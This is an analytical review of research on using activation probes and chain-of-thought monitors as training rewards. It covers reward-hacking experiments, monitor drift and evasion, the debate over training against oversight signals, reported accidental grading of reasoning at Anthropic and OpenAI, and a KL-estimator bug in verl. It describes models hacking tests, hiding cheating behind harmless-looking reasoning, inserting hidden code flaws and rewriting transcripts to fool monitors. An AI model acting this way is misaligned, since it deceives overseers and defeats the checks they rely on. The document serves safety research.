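In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to correct its own false claims. One probe located factual claims and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model kept, retracted or corrected it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and these grades provided the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, had labelled the examples used to fit the probes.

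Because the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, the score depends only on the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for generating useful training tasks, scores them with a frozen model for the same reason. Freezing prevents drift, but the probe is still in effect a small reward model, so training can overoptimize it by finding text that it scores incorrectly.

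Gemma's hallucinations fell by 58%, which Prasad and colleagues divide into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Seeing corrections earlier in a response makes later text more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix false claims already made | 13 |

Only the first part of the reduction would remain if developers used the trained model without the probes. The full reduction also requires generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the reward probes to choose among them. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no training. Training on the probes may therefore account for only about half of the total.

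The probes still worked after training. The reward probes selected about equally good corrections whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. The monitoring probes, whose scores were never part of the reward, also read the trained model's activations. When the model inserted corrections as it wrote, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. Their AUC was 0.94 before training, but that was measured in a different setup, so we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy they lost.

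The model made 63.4 factual claims per response without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. But Gemini both labelled the probes' examples and graded the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that the probes had learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked Gemini's labels by hand to reduce this risk.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested the same probe as a way to select answers and as a reward. The students trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles and fitted a probe that predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Using it as the only reward for 100 training steps raised the average probe score from 0.45 to 0.99, but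 accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The students reloaded the scoring model from the latest checkpoint each round, so it wasn't frozen, and its drift may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

### Penalizing reward hacking

Wong and colleagues tested probes that read the activations of the model being trained, which they consider the most realistic setup for large training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A response earned a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to use it in all ten runs.

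They then subtracted 3 from the reward whenever a probe flagged a response. They had fitted this probe to general examples of deception, and it caught 51% of hacks in a labelled set from this environment, with a false positive rate of about 10%. The models still learned to hack in most runs, and they ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

The rewards help explain why. Let q be the share of problems that the model solves honestly, t the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. If the penalty is 3m, the average rewards are:

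- hacking: 3.5 − 3mt
- honest attempts: 0.5 + 3q − 3mf

Honest attempts get a higher reward only if q is greater than 1 − m(t − f). The table uses m = 1, the standard penalty.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Honest success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to general deception | 51% | 10% | 59% |
| Language model that judges the text | 67% | 4% | 36% |
| Simulated monitor with 10% random errors | 90% | 10% | 20% |
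| Probe fitted to hacks from this environment | 92% | about 5% | 13% |

With the general deception probe, the model had to solve 59% of the problems for honest attempts to earn as much reward as hacking. It solved only about 35% when hacking started to spread, so hacking earned more. Doubling the penalty would lower the required success rate to 17%. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking in the experiments, but they also encouraged evasion. When the penalty was doubled and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers.

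The formula assumes that recall stays the same during training. This holds for simulated monitors because their errors are random, so the model can't learn to exploit them. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty.

### Did the penalty cause drift?

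With the general deception probe, the model first learned to write hacks that the probe misclassified even when it was run on the original model's activations. The trained model's activations drifted only after hacking had become common. By the end, this drift had lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wong and colleagues fitted the probe for this environment to hacks from three unmonitored runs and tested it on a training set with easier problems. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, the model neither learned to hack nor drifted. In seven runs with new random seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift lowered its score by 0.32. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would not have noticed that the probe was becoming less useful as a monitor.

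These findings conflict with Taufeeque and colleagues' claim that a penalty doesn't encourage drift. The strongest evidence comes from runs in which Wong and colleagues used screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. Some of these models still learned to hack, but their activations didn't drift. In this setting, neither reinforcement learning nor hacking was enough to cause drift.

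A stronger penalty was also associated with more drift, but the correlation had a magnitude of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The theory and the experiment could both be right if drift is a side effect of learning to write text with low scores. The penalty would then cause drift through the parameters that produce both the text and the activations, even though the policy gradient has no term that rewards drift. The two studies also used different environments, so neither result settles the question for other models.

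A monitor that reads only the model's text avoids drift, but the model can still learn to evade it. When Wong and colleagues used a language model as a judge to penalize hacks during training, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three runs. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second monitor is therefore a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can fail in a similar way.

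### Better ways to apply a monitor

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons in two other environments by combining screening with a lower threshold and easier training examples. One environment rewarded a medical chatbot partly for agreeing with patients' wrong guesses. The improved probe method cut this behaviour by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. But at the chosen threshold, the probe had a false positive rate of 48% on a labelled set, so the method can discard a large share of good responses. In the other environment, which rewarded detailed biographies, the method reduced fabrication by only about 9 percentage points.

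Earlier reports were more optimistic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which used similar coding and medical environments, reports in its abstract that the best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Wong and colleagues described reductions in hacking from 70–100% to 0% in an earlier abstract of their study, but concluded in the November 2026 version that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

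Wu and Tang got better results from activations without fitting a probe to any examples of hacking. They constructed 80 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut and used 60 of the pairs to find a "shortcut" direction. During training on programming problems, they measured how strongly each response's activations pointed in that direction. If a response was z standard deviations above its group's average, they multiplied its reward by 1 − ασ(z), where α sets the strength of the penalty. Responses below the average kept their full reward.

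Suppose a successful hack earns a reward of 3.5 before the penalty, and its probe score is one standard deviation above average. With a penalty strength of α = 1, the hack earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 2, it earns −1.6. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 84% to 25%. The table compares the stronger penalty with no penalty and with a penalty from a language model that judged the text.

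| Model | Hacking, no penalty | Hacking, text judge | Hacking, shortcut direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not tested | 18.1% |

Wu and Tang checked for drift only in models trained without the penalty, so it isn't clear whether the shortcut direction still worked as a monitor after training with it. The method is also hard to interpret because the paper describes taking the score from the last token of the prompt. That would give every response to the same prompt the same score, and therefore the same penalty.

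### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how strongly the rest of the reward favoured the bad behaviour, how good the detector was, and which model's activations it read.

| Experiment | Competing reward | Detector | Activations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Features as Rewards* | None for false claims | High AUC, well calibrated | Original model | Fewer false claims |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Undetected lies earn twice as much as the truth | 57% or 95% recall | Original model | 93% or 8% deceptive |
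| Wong and colleagues, general probe | Hacks earn as much as correct code | 51% recall | Trained model | Most runs hack; drift |
| Wong and colleagues, probe for this environment | Hacks earn as much as correct code | 92% recall | Trained model | Little hacking; drift in new runs |
| Wu and Tang | Hacks earn as much as correct code | AUC of 0.97 | Trained model | 15–25% hacking |

Having the detector read only the activations of the frozen original model prevents drift, but it doesn't make a weak detector safe. The 93% deception rate came from an experiment with this setup. Good detectors did better in both studies that varied detector quality, although the detector that read the trained model's activations was still affected by drift.

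It also matters whether the model can earn the reward honestly. In *Features as Rewards*, the model could often do so by retracting or correcting a claim, and nothing else in the reward encouraged it to keep a false one. In the programming experiments, the model often couldn't solve the problem, and an undetected hack earned the full reward. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%. In Wu and Tang's experiments, easier problems also stopped Phi-4-mini from returning to hacking, but not Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them.

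No experiment varied all these factors together, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in deception between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They expect lie detectors to be more accurate on larger models, but also expect larger reward models to learn a detector's gaps from fewer examples. Developers of reasoning models tend to use weak KL penalties, which would remove one of the protections that worked in these experiments.

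## Should a signal used for oversight ever be used for training?

Oversight of a model means checking it for bad behaviour, for example with a probe or a second language model that reads its output. Some researchers think developers should never train on such a check, because the model may learn to pass it without behaving better. Others think this rule is too strict, because all safety training relies on some imperfect measure of good behaviour. The two groups disagree about how often training removes bad behaviour instead of hiding it, and about whether developers would have another way to detect hidden bad behaviour.

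### The selection argument

The argument for a ban has three premises:

- A check tells developers something only if the model could have failed it.
- Training on the check selects for models that pass.
- A model can pass because it behaves well, or because the check misses its bad behaviour.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, of which 100 are bad. A monitor flags 80 of the bad models and none of the good ones. If the developer discards the flagged models, 920 remain, of which 20 (2.2%) are bad. The developer could instead train the flagged models until the monitor flags none of them. The number of bad models left would then depend on how many of the 80 the training actually fixes.

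| Share of flagged models truly fixed | Bad models left | Share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 60 | 6% |
| 95% | 24 | 2.4% |
| 100% | 20 | 2% |

The monitor raises no alarm in these cases. Training has to fix about 98% of the flagged models to do as well as discarding them.

If training on the monitor fixes any of the flagged models, it leaves fewer bad models than the original 100. But the developer can no longer use the monitor to tell which models are bad. Before training, 10% of all models were bad, compared with 2.2% of those that passed. After training that fixes half of the flagged models, every model passes and 6% are bad, so a developer who still relies on the 2.2% figure underestimates the risk by almost a factor of three.

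A more accurate monitor helps discarding much more than it helps training, if training still fixes the same share of models. If the monitor catches 99 of the 100 bad models, discarding leaves 0.1% bad, but training that fixes half of them still leaves 5%. Accuracy may also raise the share that training fixes, since a better monitor is harder to evade, as Cundy and Gleave found with lie detectors. The dispute is mainly about how large that share is, which no general argument can determine.

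### Discarding models instead of training them

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the debate, summarizes a similar argument that Matt MacDermott made in 2025. In his example, developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If developers penalize failure during training, the training makes that change to misaligned models, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If developers instead discard each model that fails and try another idea, aligned and misaligned models are equally common among those that pass, so the chance is 50%.

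Discarding models that fail the test requires much more training, though. Only 18% of models pass in this example, so developers would need to train five or six, on average, to get one that passes. They also need training ideas that fail for different reasons. If one flaw in the training data makes every model misaligned, retraining only produces misaligned models until one happens to pass. Discarding also helps little when the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of passing models are aligned.

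MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier test results, rather than chance, to choose which ideas to try next. This makes discarding somewhat more like training.

In its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic measured how much repeated attempts help a model evade a monitor. It had the model rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train on this monitor, but the result suggests how quickly the monitor could lose its value if it did.

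### Training on a model's written reasoning

The best-known evidence for a ban comes from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Training usually rewards only the final result, so it puts little pressure on a model to keep such statements out of its reasoning. Current models also need the text as working memory for tasks that take many steps. A second language model can therefore read the reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour.

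In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when developers add a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to the reward. They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran or making the tests skip themselves. A monitor that read the reasoning detected cheating far more accurately than one that saw only the model's actions.

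According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a small amount of training with the monitor's penalty produced a more capable model that cheated no more than one trained without it. With further training, the model learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked harmless. In a simpler task designed to make cheating easy to measure, the penalized model cheated less than an unpenalized one but still fairly often, and the monitor missed the remaining cheating.

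This matches the middle rows of the table, in which training fixes some of the bad behaviour and hides the rest. Mowshowitz suggests that the gains came first because not cheating is an easier way to avoid the penalty than fooling the monitor, so training produces it sooner. Developers who wanted to stop training before concealment begins would need a separate measure of cheating, because the monitor's score keeps improving after that point. Baker and colleagues had such a measure, but developers working on realistic tasks often don't.

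Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject suspicious responses and sample new ones. The results were mixed, so keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will be useful for filtering.

In these training runs, the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. Baker and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, and acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. Josh Levy, whose objection the survey cites, argues that this design made concealment the easiest solution, because the model only had to change what it wrote and could keep cheating in its code. A monitor that also saw the code might have made honest work easier than hiding the cheating. The experiment therefore shows that concealment can happen, but its results may overstate how often it would happen with a better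 monitor.

### What makes concealment more likely

An Anthropic experiment described in the survey supports Levy's point. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden security flaws into code while avoiding detection.

| Monitors used in training | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| One that saw only the final code | To plan subtler flaws in its reasoning |
| One that saw the reasoning and the code | To write reasoning that persuaded the monitor the flaw was harmless |
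| Both | Nothing that made its reasoning more useful for evading them |

In one experiment, two monitors with different weaknesses were much harder to evade than either alone. But the model was weaker than those available in late 2026, and its failure to evade both monitors doesn't rule out success with more training.

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, offers a more general explanation. It divides the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning. If a model is rewarded for passing tests by cheating and penalised for mentioning cheating, the two parts are in conflict, and the model can satisfy both by cheating without mentioning it. If the reasoning reward is unrelated to the output reward, the model can earn both without hiding anything. The survey suggests that rewarding clear writing may be an example. If the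 reasoning reward favours thoughts that also improve the output, the two parts are aligned, and the paper predicts that monitoring will become easier.

The experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards make reasoning harder to monitor, and found that models have difficulty learning to satisfy them. The distinction between conflicting and compatible rewards also helps explain the results with probes, which were better when models had an honest way to earn the reward. But to use this distinction in advance, developers need to know which behaviour the output reward encourages, and they often add a monitor because they don't know.

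Training on reasoning can even restore what earlier training damaged. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of a model's responses are hacks. Reasoning that looks the same for hacks and non-hacks carries 0 bits of information about whether a response is a hack, while reasoning that lets a reader identify each with 90% accuracy carries about 0.53 bits.

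They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one that had learned to conceal its intentions when trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. Their reward uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so monitors could still serve as a separate test. But the method may not reveal a model's motives, because reasoning that presents a hack as a legitimate fix can predict the resulting code very well.

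### Accidental training at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that reasoning text reached the programs or models that calculate rewards, mostly because of technical errors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes three incidents at Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training. Anthropic reported further exposure in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and Webull, an investment platform, gives the figures. OpenAI disclosed its case in May 2026, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the evidence.

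| Models | Training affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Share not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (separate, earlier error) | Under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of responses |

In these errors, unlike in Baker and colleagues' experiment, nobody told the graders to penalize bad intentions. A grader that can see the reasoning may ignore it, but it may give a lower score to a response whose reasoning looks suspicious, which would have a similar effect.

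Anthropic says it doesn't know how much the 8% error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. The affected tasks involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

To look for an effect, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning, and found no clear difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. This score, introduced by Guan, Wang and colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, without the error and got a similar score.

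Redwood Research found this mostly reassuring, and its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected responses and the grader penalized only those, it would penalize 15 of every million responses, too few to change the average scores OpenAI measured. Over a very large training run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the model had learned to suppress concerning statements of this kind.

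OpenAI also ran experiments on how much training it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and the measured properties didn't change substantially. Redwood Research accepts this for properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that a habit of mentioning rare goals might change at a different speed.

### Losing the signal without training on it

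Even a perfectly enforced ban on grading a model's reasoning might not keep that reasoning easy to monitor. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answers, so training the answers to look good can make the reasoning look good too. Newer models also learn partly from text that older models wrote, and can pick up any habits of concealment in it. Redwood Research thinks both effects could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on the accidents.

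Fixing the problems that a monitor finds also creates selection pressure. If developers repair every flaw in a training task that a reasoning monitor reveals, the remaining flaws are those that models exploit without revealing it in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. A stop-gradient on the monitor's score wouldn't prevent this selection, because it happens through the developers' decisions.

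In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that monitoring would get harder as models become more capable. The study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes also help models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities are indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. The British government's AI Security Institute found in its own pre-release tests that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing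 its work*, reports that safety researchers have a similar concern about OpenAI's Astra.

This trend both weakens and strengthens the case for a ban. If reasoning monitors will soon be less useful anyway, developers lose less by training on them. But if models are gaining more control over their reasoning, the same training pressure may lead them to conceal things sooner. The second consideration seems more important while developers still rely on the monitors, because they would be adding pressure just as models get better at responding to it.

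### Positions for and against a ban

Mowshowitz argues that developers should train on a model's final output but never on how it produced that output or on any technique for analysing the process. He says that even using a monitor's findings indirectly applies some pressure, so developers should do so sparingly. He also thinks reliable oversight justifies using a lot of computing power, since companies can't safely use a model they can't trust.

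Developers can follow this rule without estimating how much bad behaviour training would hide. Its weakness is that it treats outputs as a special case, although judges of outputs also make mistakes that training can exploit. For the same reason, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom the survey cites, objects even to training on human ratings of outputs. Few developers would accept that objection, because they rely on such training to make models helpful and honest.

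Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses this point to argue against a ban. He says that all safety training optimizes an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that a model's internals might reveal things its output can't, such as whether it behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. He therefore wants researchers to study training on internals. Bronson Schoen replied that developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning and the internals, but those who train on the internals may have nothing further to check. He also worries that companies will use any method that seems to work until somebody proves that it causes concealment. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and that breaking one kind of probe may leave others working.

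Schoen's argument gives a good reason to treat outputs differently, but it depends on what else the developer can measure. It doesn't justify permanently banning any particular signal from training.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take an intermediate position. They warn that supervising reasoning directly can make it less faithful, but accept that developers might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in alignment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry group, recommends that, all else equal, developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'". It accepts that supervising the reasoning process may prove to be the right approach even if it makes monitoring harder. The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish reasoning text, because public exposure would create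 pressure to clean it up.

These exceptions are sensible, but neither document says how much improvement would justify a given loss. A company could cite the exceptions to support almost any decision. OpenAI already trains on reasoning in deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns from examples of reasoning about safety rules. The survey describes this as less risky than penalizing bad thoughts, partly because both the reasoning and the answers in the examples follow the rules. In the method's original form, the judge used for reinforcement learning doesn't see the reasoning. Schoen objects that OpenAI hasn't shown that the method avoids concealment.

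Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has proposed a narrower rule. It would let developers train on some measures as long as they keep at least one other measure, and anything similar to it, out of training.

The earlier example shows why similarity between the monitors matters. Suppose that training on the first monitor fixes half of the flagged models and leaves 60 bad ones. If a second monitor catches 80% of these and the developer discards them, 12 of the remaining 952 models are bad, or 1.3%, which is better than using the first monitor alone to discard models. But if the second monitor has nearly the same blind spots and catches only 10%, 5.4% of the remaining models are bad. Using both monitors only to discard models could reduce the share to 0.4% if their errors are independent, though the developer would discard 96 models instead of 48.

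Kokotajlo's rule is the most convincing of these positions because developers who follow it can still discover that training has failed. But it is harder to follow than a ban, since developers have to find out whether two measures fail on the same cases both before and after training.

### Can developers replace a probe more easily than a reasoning monitor?

Supporters of probe rewards argue that probes satisfy Kokotajlo's rule better than reasoning monitors do. Developers can fit several probes to different data and layers, train on one and keep the others for checking. They can also fit a new probe after training. But if a model stops writing down its plans, no monitor that reads only its reasoning can find them. People can also read reasoning directly, so making it unreliable means they lose evidence that activations never provided.

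Some evidence suggests that a monitor can be replaced after training makes it less accurate. In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' coding tasks, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 during ordinary reinforcement learning, but a new probe fitted to examples from that task detected the cheating perfectly. Text monitors seem harder to replace, because in Wong and colleagues' experiment, training against one judge also made three others much less accurate.

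But fitting that new probe required labelled examples of cheating. In a test environment, researchers can label every response because they know how the model can cheat. If a deployed model has learned to deceive in a way nobody has noticed, developers have no correct labels for it and may label the deceptive responses as honest. Refitting is therefore most reliable for misbehaviour that developers can already identify by other means.

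*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that refitting also doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy. Repeated refitting creates another risk if each new probe goes back into the reward. Nanda is more worried about this than about training on a single frozen probe, because it could push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read. He thinks developers who train on a frozen probe can probably fit a working one afterwards. But he notes that regular refitting would probably make the training more effective, so developers will be tempted to do it.

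Probes therefore offer more ways to keep a check in reserve than reasoning monitors do, but multiple probes aren't necessarily independent. The survey calls for direct measurements of how different monitors' errors are related, as do other researchers. One proposed experiment would train a model against one detection method, then measure how much the bad behaviour falls and how much worse every other method becomes at finding what is left.

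## How can measurement and optimization be kept apart in practice?

A developer can use a stop-gradient to report one estimate while training on another, and can confirm with a small test that the code does this correctly. A stop-gradient doesn't help when people use a score to choose between models, because the choice also optimizes the score. In that case, developers need to keep some data and monitors out of those choices and record how they use them.

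### Reporting one estimate and training on another

A developer should choose the KL estimate to plot by its accuracy and the one to train on by its gradient. The code can compute them separately, with a stop-gradient on the plotted one. It can also combine them in one expression. If v is the estimate to report, b is the one to train on and sg is a stop-gradient, the expression is:

b − sg(b) + sg(v)

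The expression b − b + v equals v, but the software treats the last two terms as constants when differentiating, so the gradient is that of b. Programmers call this a straight-through estimator. The JAX documentation lists it as one use of a stop-gradient.

Suppose v is k3 and b is k2, and the toy model that answers Canberra 80% of the time answers Sydney in one sample. That sample's k3 value, 0.58, goes into the plot. Differentiating k2 gives the sample's contribution to the gradient for Canberra's logit, which is 0.73. Differentiating k3 instead would have given 1.2.

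Plotting the penalty term straight from the loss is less reliable, because its scale can depend on training settings. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to another training library, describes a setting that determines whether the loss averages over all tokens at once or first within each response and then across responses. Suppose a 10-token response has a KL of 0.1 per token and a 1,000-token response has 0.01 per token. The logged penalty is 0.011 with the first method and 0.055 with the second, even though the model is the same. Using the same formula for every plot avoids this discrepancy.

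The library logs a rough estimate of the policy's entropy so that developers can see whether the policy is losing variety too quickly, but NVIDIA's guide also advises against backpropagating through that estimate.

### The "k3+" option in verl

verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, uses the combined expression in an option called "k3+". The option reports k3 and trains on the gradient of k2, which is correct for reverse KL on fresh samples. yaof20 (2025) added it in August 2025, in a code change that mainly corrected for differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. A collaborator's comment on the change derived the error in k3's gradient and explained the remedy.

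The option didn't work. In April 2026, MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix*, reported that every option ending in "+" had, since its introduction, crashed at the first training step that computed KL. One function checks for the "+" and attaches the gradient of k2, but it first passed the full name, "k3+", to a second function that recognized only "k3". The fix, pull request 6058, passes the name without the "+". So nobody could have trained with the option on the official code for about eight months, although the manual recommended it. A copy of that manual, nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, still says that adding "+" gives unbiased gradient estimation.

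Running the option once would have revealed the crash. But the example command in the original change turned off KL in both the loss and the reward, so it never ran the new code.

The fix would have introduced a worse bug if it had also removed the "+" from the name that the first function checks. Training would have run normally and the plot would have shown the correct k3 values, but the model would have trained on the gradient of forward KL. No check of the plotted values could have found this. MaxwellJryao added one test that compares the values and another that compares the gradient of "k3+" with that of k2. The test file runs in under five seconds without a GPU.

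The tests don't cover a remaining mistake in one of the fix's two example configurations, which puts "k3+" in the reward. Only an estimate's value matters in the reward, so the "+" has no effect there and the penalty is plain k3, which made training collapse for Shah and colleagues. The comment on the 2025 change contains the same mistake, since it recommends k1 or k3 for the reward when k1 is the right choice.

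### A test for the gradient

Standard tools don't catch these errors. PyTorch's `torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck` compares a function's automatic gradient with a numerical estimate made by changing the inputs slightly. k3 passes because PyTorch differentiates its formula correctly. The error comes from the sampling, which gradcheck doesn't test.

A better test uses a policy small enough for exact calculation, as Tang and Munos did with their 100 answers:

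1. Choose a policy with few possible responses, such as two tokens at each of two positions, which gives four responses.
2. Write the intended objective as a sum over all the responses and differentiate the sum. This gives the true gradient, because the calculation involves no sampling.
3. Draw many responses, run the real training code on them, and average the gradients.
4. Compare the average with the true gradient, allowing for random error.
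5. Repeat the test with responses from an older policy.

The table applies the test to the Canberra example. The reference policy gives each answer 50% of the time, while the older policy gives Canberra 60% of the time and the current policy 80%. The weight w is the current policy's probability for a response divided by the older policy's.

| Term in the loss | Average gradient, fresh samples | Average gradient, older samples |
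|---|---|---|
| True gradient of reverse KL | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| k1 | 0 | −0.200 |
| k3 | 0.300 | 0.525 |
| k2 or k3+ | 0.222 | 0.350 |
| k3 × w, with a stop-gradient on w | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| k2 × w, with a stop-gradient on w | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| k3 × w, differentiating w | 0.222 | 0.222 |

With 10,000 fresh samples, the average gradient of k3 has a standard error of about 0.0045. The gradient's error of 0.078 is 17 times as large, so the test would detect it easily. k2 and k3+ pass on fresh samples but fail on older ones, so the last step is necessary. Zhang and colleagues derive the weight that each KL variant needs for older samples, and the test checks whether a program applies it correctly.

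The plotted value needs the weight too. On the older samples, k3 averages 0.29 without it, while the true KL is 0.193.

The test policy needs at least two positions. With only one, a loss that ignores how a token affects later tokens would pass the test, because there are no later tokens. In the earlier example with "Well" and "The", the true gradient for the first word was 0.048 and the token-level gradient was 0, a difference that a two-position test would detect.

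It's also important to test the whole update, not just the KL formula. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective for each prompt from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. The slope of the new objective is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. If a developer adds a small KL penalty to the reward before the division, the penalty is scaled by roughly the same factor, so it is about five times as strong when p is 0.01 as when p is 0.5. This happens even if the penalty uses k1, which is the correct KL estimate to use in a reward.

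Such a test might take an afternoon to write, and running it takes almost no compute. It finds mistakes in calculus and code, but it can't show that a reward model or probe measures the right thing.

### Stating when an estimate is valid

Documenting an estimate's assumptions can prevent some of these mistakes. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* names its two inputs by role, one for the distribution that produced the tokens and one for the target, so users are less likely to swap them.

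NVIDIA gives an extreme example in which the software that generated a response gave one rare token a log-probability of about −5, while the training software gave it about −15. For this token, k3 is about 9 in one direction and 22,015 in the other, so a developer who sees a spike on such a plot needs to know which direction it shows. The guide also says that the library's default KL penalty doesn't weight samples from the older policy, to match the original GRPO, and names the setting that adds a weight.

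Developers can also enforce some assumptions in code. NVIDIA's library won't start with certain incompatible settings, so a user can't train on a different objective without noticing. verl could similarly reject "k3+" in the reward.

### Optimizing a score by choosing

Even if every gradient is correct, developers still use scores to choose checkpoints, settings and training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when people repeatedly make such choices using the same holdout, a set of examples kept out of training. The paper counts deciding when to stop training as a use of the holdout.

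Making many choices based on a test score can inflate it more than picking the best of many models does. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 lists of random answers. The best list will score about 54%. But the developer can flip every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 100 lists on each question. The combined list will score about 60%, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. With 400 lists, it would score about 69%. A developer does something similar by trying many useless changes to a training method and keeping each one that happens to raise the score.

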